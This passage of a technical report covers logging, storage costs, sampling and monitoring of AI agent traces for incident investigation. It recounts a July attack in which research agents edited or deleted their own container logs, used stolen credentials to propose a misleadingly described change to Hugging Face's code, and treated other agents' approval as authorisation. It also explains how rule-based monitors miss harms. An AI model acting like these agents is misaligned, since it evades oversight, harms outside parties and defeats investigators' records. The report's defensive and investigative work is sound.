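People's decisions were also part of the incident. OpenAI staff let the tests continue after the June alert and approved their restart on July 7. Something stopped many of the agents on July 12. A log should record who approved, paused or ended a session, when they did so, and what they knew at the time.

The record should also distinguish a person's approval from an agent's. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner, another denied it on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed. In a different case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description. An AI model that reviewed the case for the investigators partly excused this because the agent had approval from the board, but that approval came only from other agents in the attack.

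#### Storage the agent cannot alter

Agents found logs inside their own containers, and some edited or deleted them. This did not affect the traces the investigators used, because OpenAI recorded those through a different mechanism that the agents could not reach.

The copy of the message board may be less reliable. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran Artifactory. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board, because they saw only failed attempts to delete messages. But they had no traces from July 19, when deletion would have been easiest. Continuously copying the board elsewhere would have removed this doubt.

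A company can make later changes detectable by chaining its records together with hashes:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *recordᵢ*)

Here *H* is the hash function, and each new hash *hᵢ* depends on the current record and the previous hash. If someone alters record 50, every hash from 50 onward changes. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company has to regularly store the latest one in a separate place.

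This protects a record after the system has written it, but if an agent falsifies a tool call, a secure log will preserve the falsehood. The best protection is a second record made outside the agent's environment, for example by the network equipment or by the service that received the request. If the two records disagree, an investigator knows where to look. Hugging Face made this kind of check when it compared the agents' logs with its own server records.

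### How existing standards compare

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It calls each operation a *span*, and has a set of naming rules, called conventions, for AI models and agents. These were still under development in late 2025, when they covered the needs above unevenly:

| What an investigator needs | OpenTelemetry's conventions, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Session and parent identifiers** | Agent and conversation identifiers, and a parent for each span |
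| **Times** | A start and an end for every span |
| **Inputs and tool results** | Standard fields, off by default because the content may be sensitive |
| **Model version** | The model requested and the model that answered |
| **Monitor's verdict and version** | A standard event for an evaluation's name, score and explanation, but no dedicated field for the monitor's version |
| **Approvals** | No dedicated field |
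| **Protected storage** | Outside the scope of the conventions |

A company that adopts the conventions with their default settings would record the times and identifiers that the investigators had to reconstruct or infer, but not the text of messages between agents, which was the most important evidence in the July investigation. The company can turn on recording of that text and add its own fields for approvals and monitor versions. But other companies may not use the same names for those fields, which would make it harder to combine records after an incident involving several companies.

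Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, approach the problem from the investigator's side. They divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups, and the July attack had causes in all of them:

- System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents.
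- Contextual factors come from the agent's situation, such as the impossible tasks, the shared package store and the requests from other agents.
- Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent understood or reasoned about its task. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their traces.

Under the framework, companies should keep activity logs and give investigators access to them, along with system documentation and information about the agent's tools. A log of actions alone would reveal little about the cognitive factors. The investigators learned of the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer from the agents' reasoning and messages to each other.

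The documentation matters because even a perfect trace leaves out facts about the system that produced it. An investigator could read every command sent to Artifactory without learning that it doesn't keep its users' activity separate, which is how the agents noticed one another. Wijk and colleagues also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had selected the traces it shared.

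## What it costs to store and read every trace

The usual objection to keeping all of this for every session is that a company with a large fleet of agents can't afford it. That objection lumps together four costs:

- writing each record while the agent works
- storing it
- searching it, for example for a stolen credential
- reading it, which means having a model or a person judge what the agent did

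For text, the first three costs are small. Reading a trace costs thousands of times as much as storing it, but a company can keep a trace without reading it.

### How much space a session takes

Suppose an agent calls a model 200 times in one session. The model keeps no state between calls, so the agent's software sends the instructions, all earlier messages and all tool results with each call. This context grows from 10,000 tokens to 210,000 over the session. A token takes up about 4 bytes.

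If the system saves the whole context at every call, it saves 110,000 tokens a call on average:

200 × 110,000 × 4 bytes = 88 MB

If it saves only what is new at each call, it saves each token once:

210,000 × 4 bytes = 0.84 MB

The larger log repeats the same text up to 200 times and adds no information. For the 1,000,000 sessions the example company runs each month, the larger log totals 88 TB and the smaller one 0.84 TB.

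Real sessions repeat about as much text. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The models took in 54.9 billion tokens, but only about 430 million of those were new text from users and tools. The models wrote another 187 million. Saving every context in full would have taken roughly 90 times as much space as saving only the new text, including the models' output. The count of new text probably leaves out each session's opening prompt. If those prompts averaged 20,000 tokens, the ratio would be just under 80.

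Saving only the last context of each session would lose most of the early steps in some sessions. When a context gets close to the model's limit, the agent's software may replace the older part with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found that this happened at least once in 9.7% of sessions, and 3.7 times on average in those sessions. The system therefore has to save new text as it appears.

A much larger collection suggests that 0.84 MB is on the high side for a coding session. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains the logs of 635,886 sessions from public GitHub projects. The logs, which include prompts, reasoning text, and every tool call with its result, take up 63 GB, or about 0.1 MB a session. However, these sessions were shorter than the one in the example, with about 46 tool calls each, and the file format usually compresses its contents.

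### What storage costs

At an assumed $0.02 per GB a month, 88 TB costs $1,760 a month and 0.84 TB costs $17. Published rates are close to the assumed one. Google Cloud's mid-2026 rate for standard storage, from *Cloud Storage pricing*, works out at $0.02 a month per gibibyte, which is about 7% larger than a gigabyte. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, gives Amazon's 2026 rate as $0.023 per GB for the first 50 TB and $0.022 for the next 450 TB.

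Companies often send logs to a hosted service that keeps them searchable, which costs more. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of traces at the Chinese company Alibaba, puts the price of trace storage at $0.50 per GiB a month, 25 times Google's rate. Many hosted services also charge for data as it arrives.

| Monthly cost of storing 1,000,000 sessions | New text only (0.84 TB) | Full context at every call (88 TB) |
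|---|---|---|
| **Google, standard storage** | $16 | $1,640 |
| **Amazon, standard storage** | $18 | $1,850 |
| **Trace storage at $0.50 per GiB** | $390 | $41,000 |

These are the costs of keeping one month's sessions for one month. If the company keeps every trace for a year, it will eventually hold twelve months' worth and pay, at Google's rate, about $190 a month for the new text or $19,700 a month for the full contexts.

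### Writing and searching

Cloud storage services charge for each write as well as for space. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes to standard storage. If the system writes a separate file for each of the 200 calls in a session, a million sessions take 200 million writes. Those writes cost $1,000, which is more than storing the text for five years. With one file per session, the writes cost $5.

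A system that waits until the end of a session to write out the trace may lose all of it if something crashes first. It could instead collect the records on a machine the agent can't reach and write them out every 20 calls, which would cost $50.

Small files can also be billed as if they were larger. AWS's *Amazon S3*, the price list for Amazon's storage service, sets a minimum billable size of 128 KB per file in some of the cheaper storage classes. The new text from one call is about 4 KB, so if the company saved each call as a separate file in one of those classes, it would pay for about 32 times what it stored.

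The cheapest storage classes suit traces that nobody expects to open. In Google's archive class, 0.84 TB costs less than $1 a month, but Google bills each file for at least 365 days, even if the company deletes it sooner, and charges ten times as much for each write. Retrieving all of it once would cost about $39, plus $50 in request fees if each session has its own file.

Searching is mostly a matter of time. A machine that scans 1 GB a second takes 14 minutes to search a 0.84 TB log for a leaked password and about a day to search an 88 TB log. Moving the data elsewhere to search it can cost more than storing it. At Google's rates for sending data to the internet, moving the smaller log costs about $94 and moving the larger one costs about $9,100.

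A company can avoid most scans by keeping basic facts about each session in a separate table. Richards and colleagues do this in their dataset. Their session table, which records each session's user, model, prompt and trigger, is 243 MB, while the table of log entries is 63 GB. Someone looking for every session that ran on a particular model can search the smaller table first and open only the matching logs.

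### Making traces smaller without losing anything

Saving only new text removes the repetition within a session. Text also repeats between sessions, because many start with the same instructions and tool descriptions. The system can compute a hash of each message, store each distinct message once and put the hash in the trace wherever the message occurs. If all 1,000,000 sessions in the example open with the same 10,000 tokens, this saves 40 GB of the 840 GB, or about 5%. It saves more if agents keep opening the same files.

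Suppose each call adds one message, and at each call the system lists the hashes of all the messages in the context. A typical hash takes 32 bytes, so by the end of the session the lists take up about 0.64 MB, nearly as much as the text. If each record instead points to the previous record and the new message, the hashes take up about 13 KB. An investigator can still follow the pointers back to rebuild exactly what the model received at any call. When the software replaces part of the context with a summary, it starts a new chain of records.

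General-purpose compression programs such as gzip can shrink the remaining data. They replace repeated strings with short references and might reduce ordinary text and code to a quarter of its size. That isn't enough to offset saving full contexts. Gzip only finds repeats within the previous 32 KB, so it can't remove the duplication between a 400 KB context and the almost identical one before it. At four to one, 88 MB of full contexts becomes 22 MB, which is still 26 times as large as the uncompressed new text.

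#### Separating patterns from details

Huang and colleagues built Mint, which takes compression further for the traces of ordinary software. Such a trace records how one request, say for a product page, passes through many small programs. Most requests of the same type leave almost identical records, so Mint stores the common pattern once and the varying details separately.

To find the patterns in text, it compares two strings word by word:

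similarity = (words in the longest shared sequence) / (words in the longer string)

"Copy report.txt to the backup folder" and "copy invoice.txt to the backup folder" share five of six words in the same order, so their similarity is 0.83, above Mint's threshold of 0.8. Mint therefore merges them into one pattern, "copy \<\*\> to the backup folder", and keeps the file names as details. It groups numbers into ranges, each with an upper limit three times the previous one, so it first records 20 as "between 9 and 27" and keeps the exact difference as a detail.

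Mint compresses repetitive data very well. In one hour, one of Alibaba's services produced 146,985 traces, which Mint reduced to 8 patterns for whole traces and 11 for the steps within them. When Huang and colleagues kept all the details, Mint made six sets of Alibaba traces 23 to 45 times smaller, compared with 5 to 23 times for three log-compression programs.

In its best-known result, Mint cut storage to 2.7% of the original and network traffic to 4.2%, while keeping a record of every request. But in that test, it kept the details only for the 5% of requests that the researchers had marked as abnormal. For the rest, it kept just the patterns, with names blanked out and numbers given as ranges.

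Approximate traces were useful at Alibaba, where engineers often want to know which programs a request went through, but they would be much less useful for judging an agent. "Delete \<\*\>" could describe an agent clearing its own temporary files or destroying a customer's database. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents put their messages in folder names, which Mint would probably discard as details.

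The lossless figures may not hold for agents either. Tool calls have a regular format, but reasoning, code and file contents vary much more than requests for a product page. Huang and colleagues didn't test agent traces, so a company would need to measure the saving on its own data before counting on it. At $16 a month for the new text, compression may not be worth the effort.

### Images, recordings and large files

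Agents that operate a computer through its screen produce far more data. If an agent takes a 500 KB screenshot at each of its 200 calls, the screenshots add 100 MB to the session, about 120 times the size of its text. Storing the screenshots from a million such sessions takes 100 TB and costs about $1,900 a month at Google's rate. An hour of screen recording at a modest quality of one megabit per second takes up 450 MB, so storing a million hour-long recordings costs about $8,400 a month at the same rate. At $0.50 per GiB, those recordings would cost about $210,000 a month.

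A few large files can have the same effect. If one session in a hundred downloads a 10 GB dataset, storing the copies adds 100 TB. The system can instead store each file's address, version and hash, which are enough to identify the file but not to recover it if the original disappears. The company may need copies of files the agent changed or deleted.

Screenshots often repeat, so the system can store identical ones once. Reducing their resolution saves more space, but a reviewer may then not be able to read a file name or a warning that the agent saw.

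### What it costs to have a model read everything

The 1,000,000 sessions contain 210 billion tokens of new text. At $1 per million tokens, having a model read all of it once costs $210,000, enough to store the same text at Google's rate for more than a thousand years.

Zhu and colleagues list what the model companies charged in June 2026. Newer models have come out since, so a company should redo the sum with the price of the model it uses:

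| Model | Price per million input tokens | One reading of 1,000,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | $1.00 | $210,000 |
| **GPT-5.4** | $2.50 | $525,000 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | $3.00 | $630,000 |
| **GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8** | $5.00 | $1,050,000 |

The verdicts add little. If Haiku writes 200 tokens about each session, at $5 per million, they cost $1,000 in total.

This assumes that the monitor reads each session once, after it ends. A monitor that must approve each action before it happens needs the earlier context every time. If it rereads the whole context at each of the 200 calls, it reads 22 million tokens a session, which costs $22 million for a million sessions. Model companies charge about a tenth as much for text recently processed and kept in a cache. At Haiku's cache prices, checking each action before it happens costs about $2.4 million, still more than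 ten times the cost of reading everything once afterwards.

Human reviewers are slower and more expensive. The session's 210,000 tokens come to about 160,000 words, which would take a person more than ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. The $5 assumed earlier for a review covers only a summary and a few suspicious steps, so reviewers who work that way depend on whatever selected those steps.

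#### The bill for the Hugging Face investigation

Close reading can be expensive. For the outside investigation of the July attack, Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits over six days on about 1,300 traces, or around $300 a trace.

The $400,000 covered many analyses of the same traces, such as finding the author of a message, estimating times, and searching for falsified tool calls. The investigators often used large groups of AI agents that delegated work to one another and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. If the average trace had 5 million tokens and reading cost $5 per million, one pass over all the traces would have cost about $32,500, so $400,000 would have paid for about twelve passes. Storing the same text would have cost about 50 cents a month.

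They also ran into a limit on speed. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, then 180 million and finally 400 million. Reading the 210 billion tokens in the example would take more than three and a half days at the first rate and about nine hours at the last. A company that needs to search a month of sessions during an emergency should find out beforehand what rate it can get.

#### Keeping everything and reading some of it

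In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. At 4 bytes a token, that is 10 GB, which costs about 20 cents a month to store. Reading them all with a model priced at $1 per million tokens would cost $2,500, or about 6% of the cost of the runs.

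They used a model to help analyze the logs for only four of the nine benchmarks. Kirgis (2025) gives the numbers in a talk on the project, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, as 2,184 analyzed traces out of about 25,000.

Even this partial reading showed that some agents had looked up the answers online instead of solving the task, and that others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. It also uncovered a data leak in the software around one agent. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs, but they threw out that agent's results. If they later suspect a similar problem in one of the other five benchmarks, they can read its logs without running the agents again.

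### Using a cheap check to decide what to read

A company can reduce the cost of live checking by having simple rules pick out the actions that a model should examine. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a system of this kind in October. It has four steps:

1. The system records every event in a log that the agent can't alter.
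2. Before each action, rules check the action and what came before it. One rule might look for a risky command, and another for sensitive data followed by a message to an outside address.
3. If a rule fires, a model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, examines the action along with the recent part of the trace.
4. The system stops the agent if the model calls one action malicious or three actions suspicious.

The researchers had a model write the rules and improve them over five rounds, using examples of harms the system had missed and harmless runs it had wrongly flagged.

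They first compared the system with a model that audits every action, using past runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of office tasks. The test had 81 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones:

| | Every action audited | Rules choose the actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful runs detected** | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| **Harmless runs flagged** | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| **Audits per run** | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| **Tokens per run** | 47,800 | 14,600 |

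With the rules, the system used 69% fewer tokens and detected 59 harmful runs, compared with 66 for the full audit. It missed ten runs that the full audit caught and caught three that the full audit missed. With so few runs, the difference could be partly chance. In five of the ten missed runs, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the harm, such as a click on a web page that the trace recorded only as a click on a numbered element. In the other five, the model looked at the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

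The larger savings come from two small simulations, one of an attacker trying to obtain a secret key and one of a compromised agent trying to destroy a data store. Each had ten attacks and ten harmless runs. The rules cut token use by 82% and 86%, and the system caught all 20 attacks with no false alarms. But the harmless runs didn't include legitimate work with sensitive data, and the rules hardly ever sent anything from them to the model. Agents in a real company routinely use passwords and delete files for good reasons, so the rules would fire more often there.

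Zhang and colleagues also counted a detection each time Anthropic's safety filter refused to let the model examine a trace. Of the cheaper system's 59 detections, 14 came only from refusals. If refusals aren't counted, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the full audit's as low as 64.2%. A refusal doesn't show that the model understood what the agent was doing, though it may be a sensible reason to stop the agent.

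In the example, a 69% cut would reduce the cost of live checking from $2.4 million to about $760,000. Whether that saving justifies a lower detection rate depends on the harms the rules miss. The system records every event before the rules choose any, so the company can estimate those harms later by running the full audit on a random sample of the actions the rules passed.

### When full-trace logging is too expensive

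The company's monitor reads all 1,000,000 sessions whether or not the system keeps them, so flag-only logging saves only the cost of storing the 998,000 unflagged traces, about $16 a month.

The comparison holds for larger fleets too. A million tokens take up 4 MB, which costs less than a hundredth of a cent a month to store at Google's rate. Reading them costs $1 even with a cheap model, or 10 cents from a cache, and an agent's model has to read all of its text at least once. Zhu and colleagues' sessions cost an average of $9.70 each at list prices. A million of them would cost $9.7 million to run, and storing the new text for a month would add less than a thousandth of one percent to that. Having a small model read it once would add about 2%, a real but not prohibitive expense.

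Session costs vary widely around the average. The median session cost $0.61, while the most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each. A few very long sessions will therefore account for much of the storage and most of the reading. If a company saved money by having its monitor skip long sessions, it would miss the ones in which an agent had the most opportunity to do harm.

The objection is stronger if the company saves full contexts in an expensive hosted service. At $0.50 per GiB, a year of sessions stored that way would cost about $490,000 a month. Saving only new text, or moving older traces to ordinary storage, can solve this without dropping any sessions. The storage may also cost less than the engineers' time needed to build the logging, control who can open the traces and protect the private material in them.

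Storage can be too expensive when most of the data never passes through a model, as with screen recordings and low-level records of every file and network connection that a machine's programs use. Ordinary web traffic is the extreme case. Huang and colleagues report that one e-commerce system at Alibaba generates about 20 pebibytes of traces a day, more than 20,000 times the example company's new text for a month. At Google's standard rate, keeping a single day's traces would cost around $400,000 a month, and keeping thirty days' worth would cost about $12 million a month. A company with that much data has to drop some traces altogether.

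## Choosing which traces to keep when not all can be kept

Engineers who run large websites had to choose which traces to keep long before anyone ran fleets of AI agents. One web search can involve thousands of machines, and its trace records what each of them did and how long it took. Engineers can't keep the traces of billions of requests, so they have developed several ways to choose among them. Network security teams, who also have too much traffic to record in full, often keep a small part of every record instead.

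### Deciding before the work starts

In *head sampling*, the system randomly decides whether to trace a request when it starts. It passes the decision to every machine that works on the request, so either all of them record it or none do. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google traced about one request in 1,024 this way.

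Google sampled so few requests partly to keep its services fast. In a test on web search, tracing every request made responses 16.3% slower on average. Tracing one in four made them 6.4% slower, and at one in 16 or fewer the slowdown was too small to measure reliably. The slowdown matters much less for agents, because Dapper took about 0.2 microseconds to start and end the record of one operation, while a call to a large language model usually takes seconds.

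Sigelman and colleagues also argue that a small sample is enough, because a notable pattern that appears once in a busy service will appear thousands of times. That is reasonable for a slow database, but harmful agent sessions are much rarer. The example company's monitor catches 400 harmful sessions each month. A sample of one in 1,024 would contain 0.4 of them on average, and none in about two months out of three.

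The big advantage of head sampling is that its choice of traces doesn't depend on the monitor. The sample includes missed harms in proportion to their numbers, so the company could use it to estimate the monitor's recall. But keeping one in 1,024 gives only about 975 unflagged sessions a month. If reviewers found no harm in any of them, the monitor could still have missed about 3,000 harmful sessions.

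Google had a milder version of this problem, because sampling at the standard rate could miss important events in its quieter services. It began to replace the fixed rate with a target number of traces per second, so that a quiet service records a larger share of its requests. The sampling probability then varies between traces, and the system stores it with each one.

### Deciding after the work ends

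In *tail sampling*, the system records every request and decides what to keep once it has seen what happened. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents a common version, which is part of the Collector, a program that gathers traces from other programs:

1. The Collector groups the incoming spans (records of single operations) by trace and holds them in memory.
2. It waits, by default for 30 seconds.
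3. It checks the trace against a list of rules, such as "keep it if it contains an error" or "keep 10% by chance".
4. It passes the trace on to storage or discards it.

SigNoz, which sells monitoring software, gives a typical set of rules in its documentation. The Collector keeps every trace with an error, every trace that took more than a second, and 5% of the rest.

If a company keeps only the agent sessions that its monitor flagged, it is still doing flag-only logging, but with whole sessions instead of single actions. The 2,000 complete traces help an investigator see what an agent did before the flagged action. But the company discards the other 998,000 sessions, so it still can't estimate its missed harms or test a lower threshold. Adding SigNoz's 5% rule would save about 49,900 unflagged sessions a month, which the company could use for both.

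The default settings suit web requests, which take seconds, better than agents, which may work for hours. If the Collector waits 30 seconds, it decides whether to keep the trace when the agent has barely started. It applies that decision to later spans for as long as it stores the decision, then treats any further spans as a new trace and decides again. If an agent does something harmful in its third hour, the log may therefore contain that hour but not the first two.

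A longer wait needs more memory. The Collector holds up to 50,000 traces by default, which would take 42 GB for sessions of the size in the example. When it runs out of room, it drops the oldest trace without checking it against the rules. Engineers can also set the Collector to immediately drop any trace above a maximum size, but this would remove the longest sessions. It's simpler to write every session to disk as the agent works, then use the rules to decide which traces to delete when the session ends.

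### Saving the recent past when something goes wrong

A car's dashboard camera records all the time, overwrites old footage, and saves the most recent stretch if it detects a jolt. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, apply this idea to traces and call it *retroactive sampling*. Their system, Hindsight, works like this:

1. Each machine writes a trace of every request it handles to its own memory, without sending it anywhere.
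2. The request leaves a "breadcrumb" on each machine, which is the address of another machine that worked on it.
3. If a program notices a symptom, such as an error or a slow response, it raises a trigger.
4. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs from machine to machine. Each one sets aside its part of the trace and sends it to permanent storage.
5. When a machine's memory fills up, it overwrites the oldest traces that no trigger has claimed.

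The researchers compared the three methods on an imitation of an Alibaba system with 93 services. They marked 1% of requests at random as problems and counted how many of those each method saved complete:

| | Problem requests saved complete | Loss of peak capacity | Most network traffic used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head sampling at 1%** | About 1% | Almost none | 1.4 MB a second |
| **Tail sampling** | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB a second |
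| **Hindsight** | 99% to 100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB a second |

At the highest load, tail sampling saved fewer complete problem traces than head sampling did, because the overloaded collector lost parts of nearly every trace. A version of tail sampling that made each request wait until the collector accepted its data saved more traces but cut peak capacity by 42%. A company could buy more collectors, but a tail sampler has to take in all the data, 100 times as much as a 1% head sample.

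Hindsight's 99% measures how well it saves traces, not how well it detects problems, because the test software marked the problem requests and raised a trigger for each one. If an agent monitor raised the triggers instead, it would raise none for a harm it missed, and Hindsight would overwrite the trace. Retroactive sampling alone is therefore no better than flag-only logging for estimating missed harms.

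It is much better for incidents that involve several requests, because a trigger can also save the traces of other requests. In a test on a file storage system, a burst of 10 expensive requests clogged a queue, and the first trigger came from a harmless request that had waited behind them. Each trigger also saved the 10 previous requests, and together the triggers captured all 10 expensive ones, along with 17 others. Similarly, a monitor might flag an agent that used a stolen password, when the more important trace belongs to the agent that found and posted the password.

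The method fails if the trigger comes after any machine has overwritten its part of the trace, because the trace is then incomplete. *The Benefit of Hindsight* reports that with 10 MB of memory per machine, nearly every trace survived when the trigger came at once, 58% survived a delay of half a second, and fewer than 20% survived a delay of 0.6 seconds. With 100 MB, more than 90% survived a delay of three seconds. The default of 1 GB allows a delay of about a minute.

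People who review agents may take days to recognize an incident, so keeping only the last minute of activity doesn't help them. But agents produce text slowly enough that an ordinary disk can store it. The example company's million sessions a month produce about 28 GB a day.

### Recording the chance of selection

To estimate totals from a sample, the company has to weight each trace by its chance of selection, as it did with the near misses. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specification, still under development, describes how to store that information with the trace.

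Each trace gets a random whole number *R* between 0 and 2⁵⁶ − 1. If the system wants to keep a share *p* of traces, it calculates a rejection threshold, which has nothing to do with the monitor's threshold:

*T* = (1 − *p*) × 2⁵⁶

It keeps the trace if *R* is at least *T*, and stores *T* with it. Anyone who reads the trace later can work out how many traces it represents, which the specification calls its adjusted count:

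adjusted count = 2⁵⁶/(2⁵⁶ − *T*) = 1/*p*

At 25%, *T* is three quarters of 2⁵⁶ and each kept trace counts as 4. If a store holds 500 traces sampled at 25% and 30 sampled at 1%, they represent 2,000 and 3,000 traces, or 5,000 in all. Without the sampling rates, nobody could estimate that total from the 530 stored traces.

Every program that handles the request uses the same *R*, which keeps their choices about what to record consistent. In an example from OpenTelemetry, a website's front end records every request, its storage service one in 10 and its cache one in 1,000. Any request that the cache records has a high enough *R* for the other two to record it as well, so one trace in 1,000 is complete. If each service drew its own random number, only one trace in 10,000 would be complete.

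The shared number also helps when the system samples in stages. Suppose it first keeps 10% of traces and later cuts that to 5% of the original total. If both stages use the same *R*, the second removes half of the remaining traces, and the stored *T* rises to match 5%. With separate random draws, the second stage would keep only 5% of the 10%, or 0.5% of the original total.

The adjusted count is undefined for a trace kept for a reason other than chance, such as a session that somebody saved because a customer complained. Nobody knows how likely that session was to draw a complaint, so the company has to leave it out of the estimate unless it was also in the random sample. If the company keeps every flagged session, however, it can count each one as 1.

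Some sessions qualify to be kept for more than one reason. If the system keeps one session in 33 at random and draws one that was also flagged, that session still counts as 1, because the system would have kept it anyway. The Collector's tail sampler can work out the right value from all the rules a trace matched. As of September 2026, OpenTelemetry listed both this option and the one that records which rule kept a trace as alpha, meaning early versions that engineers have to switch on. A company that leaves both off may end up with flagged and random sessions in the same store and no reliable way to tell them apart.

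### What network security teams keep

In 2008, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California had about 10,000 computers, which exchanged about 1.5 TB a day with the outside world. Its security team could choose from three kinds of record, which roughly match the choices for logging agent actions.

- With *alerts*, a detection system saves only the packets (small units of network data) that look suspicious, sometimes with a few seconds of earlier traffic. This takes the least space, but Kornexl, Paxson and colleagues (2005), in *Building a Time Machine*, point out that it can't show what a suspicious computer did earlier.
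- *Connection summaries* record when each connection started, how long it lasted and how much data it carried. The laboratory had 218 million connections in two weeks. At an assumed 100 bytes each, the summaries would take 22 GB, about a thousandth of the traffic. They could show that a computer sent 2 GB to a stranger, but not what it sent.
- *Full packet capture* saves everything. The laboratory couldn't store that much, so its recorder skipped web traffic and several other busy services. That cut the volume to about 4% but left no record of attacks over the web.

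The researchers' system, the Time Machine, keeps the start of every connection and drops the rest. This saves a lot of space because most connections are short, and a few huge transfers account for most of the traffic. *Enriching Network Security Analysis with Time Travel* (Maier, Sommer and colleagues, 2008) describes a two-week run of a later version that kept the first 15 KB of each connection. It reduced 22.7 TB of traffic to 0.6 TB, or less than 3%, and took 11 days to fill a 500 GB disk. On a busier university network in Munich, a 2.1 TB disk held about four days of recordings.

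The start of a connection is often the most useful part because it usually contains the login and the name of the requested file. The laboratory used an early version to confirm a break-in from a web server's reply that nobody had looked at until three days later. The laboratory's ordinary recorder had missed the reply because it skipped web traffic.

The Time Machine still used alerts to select what to keep longer. For a serious alert, it permanently saved the connection and everything the suspicious computer had sent or received in the previous hour. It also stopped truncating its recordings of that computer's future connections. Over the two weeks, the detection system sent 66,000 notifications, 98% of them about computers scanning the network for weaknesses. After removing those and the duplicates, it requested the traffic of 427 connections and 376 computers.

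The saved traffic also helped the team dismiss false alarms. In a common attack, somebody asks a web server for its password file. The request looks alarming but usually fails, and only the reply shows whether the server sent the file. Similarly, if a monitor saved an agent's tool call without the result, reviewers couldn't tell whether the call had succeeded.

The Time Machine loses whatever comes after the first 15 KB of a connection. When a laboratory computer downloaded a malicious program, the saved copy was cut off at this limit. An attacker who knows the limit can also wait until the connection has passed it before attacking. Maier and colleagues suggest varying the limit at random so that attackers can't predict it.

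Truncating individual tool results makes more sense than keeping only the start of each agent session, since harm often comes after many harmless steps. If the log keeps the first 20 KB of each result, plus the size and hash of the whole, a 10 GB download takes up almost no space. However, if somebody hid a malicious instruction on page 40 of a long document, the log would show the agent's strange behavior but not its cause. A company could reduce this risk by keeping full results for the sessions it most wants to understand, such as the flagged ones.

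### Keeping the links between events

Many companies run *endpoint detection and response* tools, which record what programs do on laptops and servers and raise an alert when the activity resembles a known attack. The logs are huge, and many of the alerts are false. *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) presents RapSheet, a system for dealing with both problems. It links alerts into a graph of causes and effects, then scores the whole graph by the order in which the alerts occurred. In a test with a commercial Symantec tool, it ranked real attacks above false alarms.

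RapSheet can also replace the full log with a "skeleton" that keeps just enough events to connect existing alerts with future ones. This reduced long-term storage by up to 87%.

Suppose an email attachment starts a program, which raises an alert. The program writes 500 files, and a month later one of them starts another program, which raises a second alert. To connect the two alerts, the tool needs a record that the first program wrote that file. It doesn't need the contents of the other files or the thousands of routine events unrelated to either program. But no one can predict which of the 500 files will matter, so the tool has to keep a record of which program wrote each of them.

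For agents, a similar graph could record which session started another, wrote a message or used a credential, without storing any text. It would have been small and very useful in the July attack, when investigators had to work out which of about 1,200 agents had influenced which. But a graph of official assignments would have missed most of the links, because the agents delegated work informally. A graph without text also couldn't show what the agents were trying to do.

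A skeleton built around alerts also has the basic weakness of flag-only logging. If no part of a harmful chain raises an alert, nothing triggers the system to keep the chain.

How much detail the tool records also matters. *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry* (Liu, Inam and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on these graphs used detailed logs from Linux and similar systems. Commercial tools record less, which makes causes harder to trace. Fuller logs can be valuable even if nobody reads them in time to stop an attack. After hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax, the company's audit logs were good enough to reconstruct the intrusion and estimate the damage accurately, according to *Can Data Provenance Put an End to the Data Breach?* (Bates and Hassan, 2019).

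### Sampling sessions instead of actions

Suppose the example company can keep only 1% of its data. Its agents take about 200 million actions a month, so it could keep either 2 million actions chosen independently or 10,000 whole sessions chosen at random. Both take about the same space.

If an incident takes six actions in one session, the chance that the sample of actions contains all six is

0.01⁶ = 1/1,000,000,000,000

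or one in a trillion. The sample of sessions contains all six with a chance of one in 100. With 500 such incidents a month, the company would expect five complete records from sampling sessions and essentially none from sampling actions.

Sampling individual actions estimates simple rates, such as how often agents open a password file, more precisely than sampling whole sessions. This is because 2 million scattered actions are more varied than 2 million from the same 10,000 sessions. But a reviewer often can't tell whether an action such as "delete old_results" was harmful without knowing what the user asked for and what the agent did before.

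#### Keeping linked sessions together

The same arithmetic applies to incidents that involve several sessions. If six agents each contribute a step and the system samples their sessions independently at 1%, the chance of a complete record is again one in a trillion. The system has to keep or drop all six sessions together to bring that chance back to one in 100.

The system can give every session in a group the same OpenTelemetry random number, *R*, so that the sampling rule treats them alike. When one agent starts another, the second session should inherit *R* from the first.

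Deciding which sessions belong together is harder. In July, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working separately, so grouping sessions by official assignment would have separated them. Grouping them by the test that launched them would have been better, but that test had tens of thousands of agents, and a random draw of groups would have kept or dropped them all at once.

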